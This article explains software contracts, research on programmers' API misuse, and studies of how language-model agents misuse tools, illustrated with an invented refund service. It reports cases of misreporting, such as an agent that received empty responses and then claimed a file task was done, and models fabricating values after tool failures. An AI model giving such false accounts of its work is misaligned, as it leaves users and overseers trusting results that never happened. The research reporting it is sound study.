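# Contracts for AI Agent Tool Calls and the Lessons of Research on API Misuse

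## What a contract is, and what a tool call is

A software contract is a written statement of what must be true before an operation runs and what will be true after it finishes. The idea goes back to work on program correctness in the late 1960s, and programmers have since used it to document code, test it and decide who is at fault when it fails. AI agents, programs that let a language model choose the next action, now call the same kinds of operations that programmers do. An agent can look up an order, refund it and email the customer, and any of those steps can go wrong in ways that a contract could rule out.

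The agent reaches these operations through an application programming interface (API), the set of operations that a piece of software offers to other programs. Take the refund service of an invented online shop. Its API has four operations:

- `get_order` returns who placed an order, what they paid and how much the shop has already refunded.
- `verify_customer` checks that the person asking owns the account.
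- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` sends money back.
- `send_email` writes to the customer.

A programmer who uses this API sees the names, the arguments and perhaps a page of documentation, but usually not the code behind them. She can't learn from the name `issue_refund` that she has to verify the customer first.

### The Hoare triple

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a compact way to write down what a piece of program achieves. Later authors mostly write it as

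{P} C {Q}

where C is the program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Read aloud: if P is true before C starts, then Q will be true when C finishes. A triple for the refund service (much too short to be the full contract) might be

{at least $15 of the order is still unrefunded} issue_refund(order, 15) {the refunded total is $15 higher}

Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. The precondition is "true", so any non-negative whole numbers are allowed. That includes y = 0, where the loop never ends because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged. The triple is still correct because it covers only runs that finish, as Hoare pointed out. Anyone who puts a contract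 on a network service needs a separate way to handle calls that never return, usually a time limit.

Triples also chain. If C₁ ends in a state where R is true, and C₂ needs R to be true at its start, then C₂ can safely follow C₁. For example, if `verify_customer` ends with a verified customer, and that is all `issue_refund` needs, the refund can come next without a further check. Hoare also argued that conditions on the values before and after a subroutine are the most rigorous way to document how to call it.

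### Design by contract

In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), Bertrand Meyer turned these conditions into a working method for programmers, which he had built into his programming language Eiffel. His example is a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party benefits from the other's obligation, since the client gets a delivery and the courier never has to deal with parcels that are too big or unpaid.

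In software, the caller corresponds to the client and the operation to the courier. The caller must ensure that the precondition is true, and the operation must then ensure that the postcondition is true. If the precondition is false when the call arrives, the bug is in the calling code, and the operation is not obliged to do anything for the caller, just as the courier can leave a 40-kilogram crate on the pavement. If the precondition was true but the postcondition is false at the end, the bug is in the operation.

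Meyer concluded from this that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the operation, never in both. He was arguing against "defensive programming", the advice to check everything everywhere in case someone else forgot. He wrote that redundant checks add code, and that more code means more places for things to go wrong. The caller has to guarantee the precondition but doesn't always have to test it, because the previous call may already have ensured that it holds.

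When an operation has no written precondition, Meyer treats the precondition as "true", which means that the operation accepts every call and its author has to handle whatever arrives. If the shop never wrote down that a refund cannot exceed what the customer paid, then by Meyer's rule an excessive refund is a bug in the refund service, however unreasonable the call was. This matters for agents because most operations have no written contract. *Inferring Concise Specifications of APIs* (Singleton, Leavens and colleagues, 2019) reports that even widely used libraries mostly lack them, apparently because writing a contract takes about as much effort as writing the code.

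The remaining part of a contract is the invariant, a condition on the data rather than on any single operation. For the shop, one invariant is that the total refunded on an order does not exceed the total paid. In Meyer's version, the invariant must be true once an object has been created and after every operation that outside code can call, but it may be temporarily false while an operation is running.

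Eiffel can check all of these conditions while a program runs, and a failed check raises an exception. By default it checks only preconditions. Meyer's reason was that a released library is usually well tested, while the new program calling it is full of mistakes, which tend to show up as bad arguments. The same reasoning fits an agent rather well, since the tools are often old code and the agent writes each call anew.

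He also warned that a precondition can become false between the check and the call. For example, a caller may check that a queue has room, but another processor may fill the queue before the caller adds its item. This problem matters more now than it did for most programs in 1992. A refund agent faces it whenever a human colleague or another agent can refund the order between its `get_order` and `issue_refund` calls.

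### How an agent calls a tool

When an agent uses an API, each operation becomes a "tool", and a tool call is the model's request that the surrounding program run a named operation with given arguments. The details vary between systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, is a good reference point because so many systems use it. The project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits when it announced its 28 July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That release is still current, and the project's November roadmap schedules the next for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

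MCP has a client, which is the program that runs the model, and a server, which offers the tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call goes like this:

1. The client fetches the list of tools from the server and shows the definitions to the model.
2. The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments. At this point there is only text, and no money has moved.
3. The client sends the request to the server. It should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations first.
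4. The server validates the arguments and runs the operation.
5. The server returns a result, and the client passes it to the model, which either makes another call or answers the user.

The server reports failures in two ways. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which the client may or may not show to the model. A failure inside the tool produces an ordinary result with an error flag, which the client should show to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. In the specification's example, a booking is rejected with the message that the departure date must be in the future. This requirement is a precondition, but it is written in the server's code, and the model is told of it only after making a call that violates it.

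MCP servers must validate all tool inputs. This is close to the defensive style that Meyer rejected, but there is a good reason for it. Meyer could leave the precondition to the caller because a programmer writes the calling code once, and a bug stays fixed once she corrects it. When a model makes a bad call, the caller is still at fault under his rule, but there is no line of calling code to correct, only a prompt to reword or a model to retrain. Knowing that the caller is at fault is therefore less help to a developer in finding where to make the repair than it was in 1992. Ordinary code has to do the check between step 2, where the model has committed to a call, and step 4, where the call takes effect.

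### What a tool schema leaves out

The tool schema is the machine-readable description of a tool's name, arguments and types. For `issue_refund` it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
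    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

Now suppose a customer paid $60 for order A-1042, and last week the shop gave her $45 back for a damaged item. She writes in to ask for "the refund on my order", and the agent makes this call:

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 60 } }
```

The call satisfies the schema because both required fields are there, the order number is a string, and the amount is a positive number. But only $15 was left to refund, so the call is wrong, and the shop ends up paying back $105 on a $60 order.

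A schema with a fixed maximum would stop a refund of a million dollars, but the right limit is different for every order and depends on a record that is not in the message. MCP now allows much richer schemas. Its July version accepts any keyword in the current JSON Schema standard, including conditional rules, according to the change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If `issue_refund` also took a reason, the schema could require a photograph whenever the reason was "damaged". Such rules can still only relate parts of the same message to each other.

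Even a refund of exactly $15 would be wrong if the agent had never run `verify_customer`. The arguments would be correct, but the schema for a single call has no field for what happened earlier. Nothing in MCP itself links one call to the next either, since the July version dropped sessions. A server that needs a link has to return an identifier from one tool and take it as an argument in another. For example, the shop could have `verify_customer` return a verification number and make that number a required argument of `issue_refund`. This is a sensible design, but the schema would check only that the agent supplied some string, so the server would have to check that the number was real and belonged to the right customer. The developer could also write "verify the customer first" in the tool's description, but that is only a request to the model, which no code enforces.

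The effects of a call are missing too. An MCP tool can have an output schema. Servers must return structured results that conform to it, but clients are only advised to check them. The schema is a limited postcondition because it constrains only the shape of the result. For example, a result with the status "issued" conforms even if no money reached the customer.

MCP's annotations come closer to describing effects. They are four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. By default, a tool with no annotations is treated as possibly destructive and unsafe to repeat. The March 2026 post on annotations from Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that many servers omit them, that a server can falsely label a file-deleting tool as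 read-only, and that clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. It distinguishes hints from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." On this view, a proposed annotation that has to be true to be useful belongs in the authorization layer or the runtime.

Even accurate hints would not have helped with order A-1042. They describe the tool, not the particular call, so the correct refund of $15 and the wrong refund of $60 have the same hints. A client could ask a person to confirm both, but the person would need to look up the order to tell which was correct. To cover particular calls, *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from 1969, writing a Hoare triple for each tool and checking it around every call.

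### Checking calls against a rule

A few more terms recur in work on both programmers and agents.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A contract, or another rule on how to use an API, in a form that a program can check | `amount <= paid - refunded` |
| Trace | The recorded sequence of calls, arguments and results in one run | `get_order`, then `issue_refund` for $60, then `send_email`, with what each returned |
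| Monitor | A program that checks a run against a specification while it happens | A script that alerts staff when a refund has no earlier `verify_customer` |
| Gate | A monitor that can stop a tool call before it executes | The same script, placed in front of the server, refusing the refund |

Precision and recall measure how well a monitor works. Precision is the share of reported violations that are real. Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor reports. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 refund calls, and 50 of them break a rule. The monitor reports 40 calls, and 30 of those break a rule. Its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

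If the monitor only sends alerts, the 10 mistaken reports take up a little staff time. If it is a gate, they are false blocks, and 10 customers with valid claims do not get their money. Neither recall nor precision is very informative alone, since a gate that refused all 1,000 refunds would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%.

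## How programmers misuse APIs

Software engineering researchers were collecting examples of broken API contracts long before agents made tool calls, although nobody had written most of those contracts down. They define an API misuse as a use of an API that violates one or more of its usage constraints, which are the requirements the API places on its callers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Java's `Iterator`, which returns the elements of a collection one at a time. The caller must check that `hasNext()` returns true before calling `next()`, which throws an exception if no elements are left.

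Plenty of bugs involve an API without being misuses. Amann, Nadi and colleagues (2016), in *MUBench*, drew the line with two examples: failing to close a stream is a misuse, but querying the wrong database column is not. The database handles the wrong query perfectly well, and the query just isn't the one the program needed. In the invented refund service, the different bugs would look like this:

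- Order A-1042 has $15 left to refund and the caller asks for $60. This is a misuse.
- The customer returned an item from one order, and the caller refunds $15 on another of her orders, which also has $15 left. `issue_refund` gets everything it requires, so this is a logic error in the calling program.
- The caller asks for the correct $15, and `issue_refund` reports success but moves no money. This is a bug inside the API.

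A misuse is harder to tell from an API bug when nobody wrote the constraint down. By Meyer's rule, the $60 refund would then be the refund service's bug. Amann and colleagues also count violations of implicit constraints as misuses, so by their definition it would be a misuse. Someone then has to decide what the API required, and the MUBench researchers relied on their own judgement.

Definitions also differ on whether a misuse must cause harm. *API Misuses* (Nielebock, 2025) defines a misuse as a use that departs from what the API's developer intended and makes the software behave badly. This definition would exclude a needless but harmless check, while the classification built on MUBench has a category for it.

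### The MUBench dataset

MUBench is a collection of Java misuses for testing the tools that try to detect them. Amann and colleagues began in 2016 with bugs that other researchers had already collected, and read through them looking for misuses:

| Source | Bugs reviewed | Misuses found |
|---|---|---|
| BugClassify (a 10% sample of bug tickets from five open-source projects) | 294 | 26 |
| Defects4J (bugs with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it) | 357 | 14 |
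| iBugs (bug fixes from three open-source projects) | 390 | 56 |
| QACrashFix (crashes related to the Android API) | 24 | 15 |

The researchers also searched SourceForge and GitHub for changes to code that used Java's cryptography library. By 2017 they had reviewed over 1,200 reports. Each entry in the dataset describes a misuse and its fix. In one entry, from Mozilla's JavaScript engine Rhino, a parser made two calls to `initFunction()` on one code path and got stuck in an infinite loop. The fix was to delete the second call.

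Bug reports cover only mistakes that last long enough for someone to report them. A programmer who sees an exception on the first test run will usually fix the code without filing a report. To find some of these unreported mistakes, the researchers also ran a survey, promoted through colleagues, friends and Twitter. In nine days, 16 developers described 17 different misuses, only 3 of which had appeared in the bug review. The sample is tiny, but with so little overlap, bug reports probably miss many everyday mistakes.

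Many respondents also gave more than one fix for the same misuse. For example, a programmer can make sure a file gets closed by calling `close()`, calling a helper function from a common library, or using a language feature that closes it automatically. A tool that checks for only one of these will flag the other two as misuses.

The resulting dataset had 90 misuses, 73 from real projects and 17 from the survey. For the 2017 study, Amann and colleagues brought the total to 100 by adding 10 hand-written examples based on earlier research into the usage instructions in API documentation. One weakness is that a single researcher made nearly all the judgements in the original review, and a second person checked only the 16 cryptography cases.

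### The kinds of misuse

The first author labelled what was wrong with each of the 100 misuses. The whole team then merged labels that meant the same thing and grouped related ones until they agreed on a scheme, which they named the API-Misuse Classification (MUC). Its two dimensions are the code element at fault and whether that element is missing or redundant.

| Element | Missing | Redundant |
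|---|---|---|
| Method call | 30 | 13 |
| Condition | 48 | 6 |
| Iteration | 1 | 1 |
| Exception handling | 10 | 1 |

Each number in the table is a count of misuses that contain the violation, so 48 of the 100 misuses lack a condition that the API requires. The numbers add up to 110 because one misuse can contain several violations. For example, code that omits a null check and never closes its file would count in two cells.

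**Method calls.** A program may leave out a call that the API requires. In Java's Swing library, for example, a programmer who adds elements to a window must then call `validate()`, or the change does not become visible. A program may also make a call that the API forbids at that point:

```java
for (String name : names) {
    if (name.isEmpty()) {
        names.remove(name);   // changes the list while the loop is reading it
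    }
}
```

The loop reads the list through a hidden iterator, and removing an element without using that iterator makes the next step of the loop throw an exception.

**Conditions.** The commonest violation in MUBench is a missing check before a call:

```java
// stockByItem is a Map<String, Integer>
int stock = stockByItem.get(item);   // item may not be in the map
```

If the map has no entry for the item, `get` returns null, and Java throws an exception when it tries to turn null into a number. Of the 48 missing conditions, 25 are null checks and 21 are checks on some other value or state. The other two occur in programs that do several things at once, for example when a program updates a shared map without first taking a lock. Redundant conditions, which Meyer objected to on principle, range from pointless to dangerous. Checking whether a list is empty just after adding something to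 it only wastes a line, but a program that requests a lock it already holds may freeze.

**Iteration.** Some calls have to sit inside a loop:

```java
synchronized (queue) {
    if (queue.isEmpty()) {    // should be "while", not "if"
        queue.wait();
    }
    process(queue.remove());
}
```

Java's documentation warns that `wait()` can return before the condition a program is waiting for is met, so the program has to check the condition again each time. Programmers can make the mistake of leaving out this repeated check, or of repeating a step that should happen only once. For example, a programmer encrypting a list of values may initialise the cipher inside the loop instead of before it.

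**Exception handling.** An API reports many of its failures through exceptions, and the caller may not deal with them properly:

```java
FileWriter out = new FileWriter("orders.txt");
out.write(order);   // if this line throws an exception,
out.close();        // this line never runs
```

Handling too many exceptions can also be a misuse. Code that catches every exception may suppress the one raised when the user presses "cancel", and then the user can't stop the program.

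The categories fit the refund service fairly well. Refunding without calling `verify_customer` is a missing call, refunding twice is a redundant call, and refunding $60 when $15 is left is a missing condition on a value.

MUC has no separate category for calls in the wrong order or with wrong arguments, though. Nielebock, Heumüller and colleagues (2020) list both as typical misuses in addition to the MUC categories in *Guided Pattern Mining for API Misuse Detection by Change-Based Code Analysis*. *API Misuse Correction* (2019) regroups 144 misuses from a dataset of Amann's by root cause, and its groups include both call order and argument values. Order may even be the largest group. Nielebock cites a study of 830 misuses from six open-source projects in which violations of call order were the most common, at between 27% and 43%.

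In *A Large-scale Study on API Misuses in the Wild*, Li, Jiang and colleagues added a third type of violation, "replaced", for cases where the programmer called the wrong operation, passed the wrong arguments or called the operation on the wrong object. One example is calling `File.mkdir()`, which creates one folder but fails if its parent folder does not exist. Programmers often needed `File.mkdirs()`, which creates the whole path. Replacements made up 38% of the misuses counted in the study, more than any other type.

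However, they counted a changed argument only when its type changed. Correcting `nextInt(10)` to `nextInt(100)` did not count, and by the same rule neither would correcting a refund from $60 to $15. So the largest study of misuse leaves out wrong values of the right type, which a tool schema also lets through.

### How common misuse is

The share of bugs attributed to API misuse depends heavily on what a study counts. Amann's doctoral thesis, *A Systematic Approach to Benchmark and Improve Automated Static Detection* (2018), attributes 9.1% of all bugs in the projects studied, including crashes, data loss and security holes, to API misuse. In the bug collections behind MUBench, misuses were 4% of the bugs in Defects4J and 9% of those in BugClassify, but 63% of the Android crashes in QACrashFix. Amann and colleagues give a combined figure of 6.6% for these three sources, although their counts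 come to 55 out of 675, or 8.1%. By either figure, misuse accounts for a fairly small minority of bugs.

Li and colleagues reported a far higher number. They compared the code before and after 528,546 bug-fixing commits (saved changes to a program's code) from Java projects on GitHub between 2011 and 2018, and counted 51.7% of the edits as corrections of an API misuse. But they treated nearly any edit to an API call within a bug fix as evidence of a misuse, and they acknowledge that such an edit may not correct one. If the shop's programmer fixes a logic error by refunding a different order, and the change involves an API call, it could easily be counted as correcting a misuse.

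Some of their categories are also closer to advice than to constraints. One is using a slower way to read the current time when a faster one exists. When the researchers proposed switching to the faster way in one Apache project, the maintainers rejected the change because it made no difference in a small sample program. The 51.7% is better read as the share of bug-fixing edits that touch API calls. The 9.1% comes closer to measuring how many bugs come from breaking an API's rules.

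Other studies look for broken rules directly in code, whether or not anyone has reported a bug. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) examined 145,095 apps downloaded from Google's app store in 2012 and found about 15,000 that used Java's cryptography functions. The researchers built a tool that traces where the keys and settings of each encryption call come from, and used it to check six rules, such as "do not use constant encryption keys". Of the 11,748 apps the tool could analyse, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

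This number counts apps, not calls, so an app with one bad call out of fifty counts the same as an app that gets every call wrong. It is also unclear who made the mistakes. Egele and colleagues left out apps that used cryptography only through eleven common libraries, but *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (2018) notes that the remaining errors could still come from other third-party code rather than from the app's own developers.

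The measured rate of misuse also depends on how many rules a study checks, because almost any large program will break at least one rule on a long enough list. Columbia University researchers later tested 1,780 popular Android apps against 26 cryptographic rules, and every app broke at least one, according to Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a systematic review, found that published misuse rates for Android cryptography range from 25% to 100%.

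In *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues ran a checking tool over 217,818 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site from which programmers copy code. They found potential API violations in 31% of the posts. These violations could cause crashes or leave files and connections open. Posts that the asker had accepted or other programmers had voted up were not necessarily more reliable. Some of the missing checks may be deliberate, since a short example may leave one out to keep its main point clear, but a programmer who pastes the example into a real program still gets code without the check.

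These studies counted bugs, edits, apps or posts, and none measured the share of API calls that are wrong. That share is the most important number for someone building a gate. In the earlier refund example, 50 calls in 1,000 broke a rule and the monitor's precision was 75%. If only 5 calls broke a rule and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would make about 3 correct reports and 10 mistaken ones, and its precision would fall to about 23%. The studies of human misuse don't show which of these situations a developer should expect.

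The bug-based studies also include only bugs that someone noticed. Of the 89 misuses in the first release of MUBench, 61 crashed the program, and crashes are among the easiest failures to notice. Weak encryption doesn't cause a crash, and Egele and colleagues found thousands of cases only because they searched for them in apps that appeared to work. An excessive refund is similarly hard to notice, because the call succeeds and the customer is unlikely to complain. So MUBench may well understate the share of misuses that cause no obvious failure, and its counts are a poor guide to which violations do the most damage.

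Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Java. A quarter of the misuses in MUBench are missing null checks, which reflects Java's handling of null as much as programmers' behavior. Even within Java, the ranking of the categories varies between datasets. Misuses involving conditions are the most common in MUBench and in a later set of 115 misuses that Nielebock describes, but in the GitHub data of Li and colleagues, missing calls outnumber missing conditions by more than two to one. Work on other languages is newer. *An Empirical Study of API Misuses of Data-Centric Libraries* (2024) collects cases from Python projects and Stack Overflow and reproduces each one to record its symptoms, which include wrong output as well as errors.

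### Why documentation does not prevent misuse

Documenting a constraint does not always prevent programmers from breaking it. The loop shown earlier, for example, removes names from a list while reading it. Java's documentation thoroughly covers both the rule against this and the consequence of breaking it, which is that the iterator throws a `ConcurrentModificationException`. Amann and colleagues found 2,854 Stack Overflow threads about this exception and reviewed the top 5%, or roughly 140 threads. In 57% of them, the person was asking how to fix this misuse.

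This shows that good documentation is not enough, though it may still help. Programmers who read the rule and followed it had no reason to post a question, so nobody knows how many there were. To measure the effect of documentation, a study would have to compare similar programmers working with and without it.

The Android study comes a little closer to comparing undocumented rules with documented ones. One of its rules concerns a common encryption method called CBC, which needs a fresh random starting value for every message. The documentation did not warn against using a constant, and 1,932 apps used one. Another rule concerns `SecureRandom`, Java's generator of unpredictable numbers, which becomes predictable if the program starts it from a fixed "seed". The documentation did warn about this, and it was the only such warning Egele and colleagues found in the cryptographic APIs they examined.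 Even so, 1,629 apps used a fixed seed.

The similar totals don't show that the warning had no effect, because the study does not report how many apps used each feature correctly, and the error rates could be very different. Of the 1,629 apps that broke the `SecureRandom` rule, 1,588 broke exactly one other rule, which was always the rule against a weak encryption mode called ECB. Only 6 broke the `SecureRandom` rule alone. It seems more likely that most of the developers copied the same few lines of code than that so many independently made the same pair of mistakes. If so, they had no reason to open the documentation for `SecureRandom`.

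Amann and colleagues cite research showing that Android developers prefer informal sources such as Stack Overflow to the official documentation, even though these sources promote many insecure uses. If a third of the example code on Stack Overflow may be wrong, the developers who rely on it will not see a correct warning published elsewhere.

Researchers have studied the quality of documentation more than whether programmers read it. Nielebock reviewed 65 papers, published between 2007 and 2023, on why programmers misuse APIs. The specific cause reported most often, in 20 papers, was missing or insufficient documentation. Five papers reported that documentation was too long, and only one reported that programmers didn't use it. These are counts of papers rather than misuses, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to study. The literature gives developers many reasons to write more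 documentation, but rather little evidence of how many misuses that would prevent.

Even a careful programmer can misuse an API repeatedly. Egele and colleagues followed one open-source password manager through two years of changes. The first version used ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so an attacker can see repetitions. The author later switched to CBC but hard-coded the starting value. A still later version used a random starting value, but generated it with Java's ordinary random number generator, which is not meant for cryptography. The program would have run normally despite each of these mistakes.

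The most common violation in the study, using the insecure ECB mode for encryption, came mostly from a default. When a programmer asked for AES encryption without naming a mode, Android's library used ECB. This happened in 5,656 apps, almost half of those analysed. Egele and colleagues recommended better documentation and a secure default. A secure default would protect programmers who never learn that there is a choice to make, but it would do nothing for the 2,000 apps whose developers asked for ECB by name.

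## How language models misuse APIs and tools

Language models learn to program largely from public code, which includes mistakes, so we might expect them to misuse APIs the way programmers do. The evidence comes from two settings. In the first, a model writes code that calls an API, and a compiler, a test or a reviewer can catch a mistake before the code runs. In the second, a model calls a tool directly during a task, as the refund agent does, and a mistake takes effect as soon as the surrounding program runs the call.

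### Mistakes in code that models write

In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 Python and 3,000 Java API calls from code on GitHub, hid part of each call and had three models fill the gap. In one task the models had to supply the name of the operation, and in the other its arguments. The models were StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. The table shows how often each model reproduced exactly what the programmer had written.

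| Model | Python, operation | Python, arguments | Java, operation | Java, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 75.6% | 77.1% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Copilot | 63.7% | 65.2% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 85.4% | 80.2% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

A completion can differ from the original and still be right. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of the mismatches by hand, and judged between 17% and 43% of them acceptable, depending on the model and task. They sorted the rest into four types. Two are familiar from research on programmers: a missing item, such as a required argument, and a redundant one. The other two are the study's additions:

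- **Intent misuse** is a real operation that does the wrong job. One model completed a function that finds the farthest point with `abs`, which returns absolute values, when the code needed the length of a vector.
- **Hallucination** is an operation or argument that does not exist. For example, one model called a `setCubic` method that nobody had written.

Hallucination was the most common type in nearly every setting, at 23% to 43% of the labelled mismatches. Intent misuse made up 20% to 30% of them when the model chose the operation, but only 4% to 7% when it filled in arguments. If the labelled sample is representative, Qwen2.5-Coder misused the API in about 10% of all its Python operation completions, and StarCoder in about 46% of all its Java ones.

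The comparison with programmers is weaker than it looks, because the models filled in one call inside code that a person had already written. They never had to decide whether to add a null check, so the most common violation in MUBench could not appear. Intent misuse also fits the definition of a misuse poorly. The call to `abs` met all of the function's requirements, so by the definition used for programmers it is closer to a logic error, like refunding the wrong order.

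In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write whole Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data or checking a server's certificate. They collected 1,080 programs per model under each of 11 conditions and discarded those that did not compile or did not use the required API. With no security advice in the prompt, 36.6% of the remaining programs from GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off) and 58.5% of those from Llama-3.3-70B contained a misuse. The earlier study that introduced these tasks found misuse in around 70% of ChatGPT's programs.

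Lu's study found constant keys, weak encryption modes and predictable seeds, all familiar from the Android research. But the researchers checked only for a fixed list of 13 misuse types, so they could hardly have found a kind of mistake that human programmers never make.

When Lu and colleagues put short descriptions of known misuse patterns in GPT-5.5's prompt, they detected no misuse in 1,016 valid programs. This is a best case, since the descriptions covered the same mistakes the researchers then looked for. Still, a developer can put such warnings in a model's prompt every time, whereas a programmer has to open Java's documentation to see the warnings there.

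Models also invent the names of whole software packages, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for somebody to install the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) checked which packages five models recommended in almost 200,000 answers to programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist when the model named them. A 2024 study had found 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open model in Churilov's sample has caught up with the commercial models, which have barely improved.

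### Mistakes in direct tool calls

For direct calls, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, give a breakdown close to what a developer would want. They turned 88 operations from three business applications into tools, generated 747 test calls, and had another model rewrite each one as a request in ordinary English. An agent then had to recover the right call from the request. They compared two models from 2024 on the 629 requests that described the original call most accurately:

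| Failure | Mistral-Large | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 3% | 1% |
| Missing argument | 9% | 19% |
| Invented argument name | 1% | 8% |
| Wrong type | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong value | 18% | 44% |
| Output the agent could not parse | 4% | 2% |
| No error | 53% | 35% |

A test can appear in several rows. The scoring was also strict. Passing "John Doe" when the user typed "john doe" counted as a wrong value, and passing the text "100" instead of the number 100 counted as a wrong type. A real service might accept these inputs. Even so, the models nearly always chose the right tool but often filled in its arguments incorrectly. Natural phrasing led to more errors in a separate comparison, where the agent handled 92% of stiff, list-like requests without error but only 65% of the most fluent ones.

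Sometimes the user's request leaves out a value that the tool call needs. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with 600 correct runs from each of four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus) and changed one input at a time. When one value was deleted from the user's request, the models filled in arguments that departed from the task in 42% to 59% of cases. Adding distracting information caused such departures in only 4% to 21% of cases. Under all of the changes, the models invented argument names at most 3.7% of the time.

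*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks to add a company to a stock watchlist but doesn't say which one. The model picks Apple, looks up its symbol and adds it. The user then names Zeta Corp, and the watchlist ends up with both companies, even though every call was well formed and succeeded.

A model can also call a tool correctly and still give a wrong answer. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, separates errors in calling a tool from "observation misuse", where the tool returns correct content and the model misreads it. Its examples include reading the date 2018 as 2008, and using only one of five statutes that a search returned.

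After a failed call, a model can make a worse mistake by claiming a result it never got. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests whether models state a value that the tool never returned, for instance after an empty result. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put files into a shared hub on Box, a file-storage service. The model tried the wrong part of the API, got empty responses, and then reported that the job was done.

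### Which failures have shrunk

Models now rarely call nonexistent tools when the software restricts what they can output. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models 60 prompts designed to provoke bad calls. Each model answered the prompts once through an interface that enforces the tool schema and once by writing its calls as free text. In total, the models made 3 calls to nonexistent tools through the enforced interface and 34 in free text. Claude Opus 4.8 made no invalid calls of any kind through the enforced interface, but in free text it made them on 13% of prompts.

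Part of that improvement comes from refusal, since Opus made no call on 70% of the enforced prompts. The prompts were also adversarial, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Enforcement did not help when Iyer merged the tools of several MCP servers into one list and asked for free-text calls. Opus then had an error rate of 57%. Most of the errors across the ten models involved a name that more than one server offered, which seems as much a fault of the list as of the model.

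Models have also become better at choosing the right tool, at least for single requests, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers. Models still have trouble with similar tools. In *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios for tools on MCP servers, the choice of tool was fully correct in only 77% of records.

Wrong values have been harder to eliminate. *Agent Seer* classifies each faulty set of arguments by its worst problem, which was a wrong value in 223 cases, a wrong type in 31, missing arguments in 16 and a wrong name in 11. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 function-calling tasks. GPT-4o, from November 2024, got 81.9% right with ordinary tool calls, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, got 72.2%. Anthropic's models ranged from 80.9% to 86.4% with no clear trend.

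Newer models probably don't understand tools less well. The scorer compares each call with a reference answer, so it may reject some reasonable alternatives. The output format also affects the score, which rose to 82.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol when it wrote a short script containing the calls instead of making them one by one. Still, the result shows that a newer model does not necessarily call tools more safely.

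The newest models still rarely ask for missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of all the questions were about something the user had left out.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that asking users for clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when their goal is unclear, but would do little to prevent constraint violations. Even the four best models in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, committed a violation in 22% to 24% of runs. That benchmark covers several classes of violation, so its figure is not a rate of tool misuse.

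### Human and agent misuse side by side

Iyer classifies bad calls by where a program could detect them. A program could detect some from the schema alone and others only from the state of the system, while some look exactly like correct calls. The last column of the table below applies this classification to the refund service.

| Misuse by programmers | Failure by agents | Refund service example | What can catch it |
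|---|---|---|---|
| Missing call | Skips a required earlier step | Refunds without running `verify_customer` | Precondition |
| Missing call | Stops before the last step | Refunds, but never sends the required email | No contract on a call |
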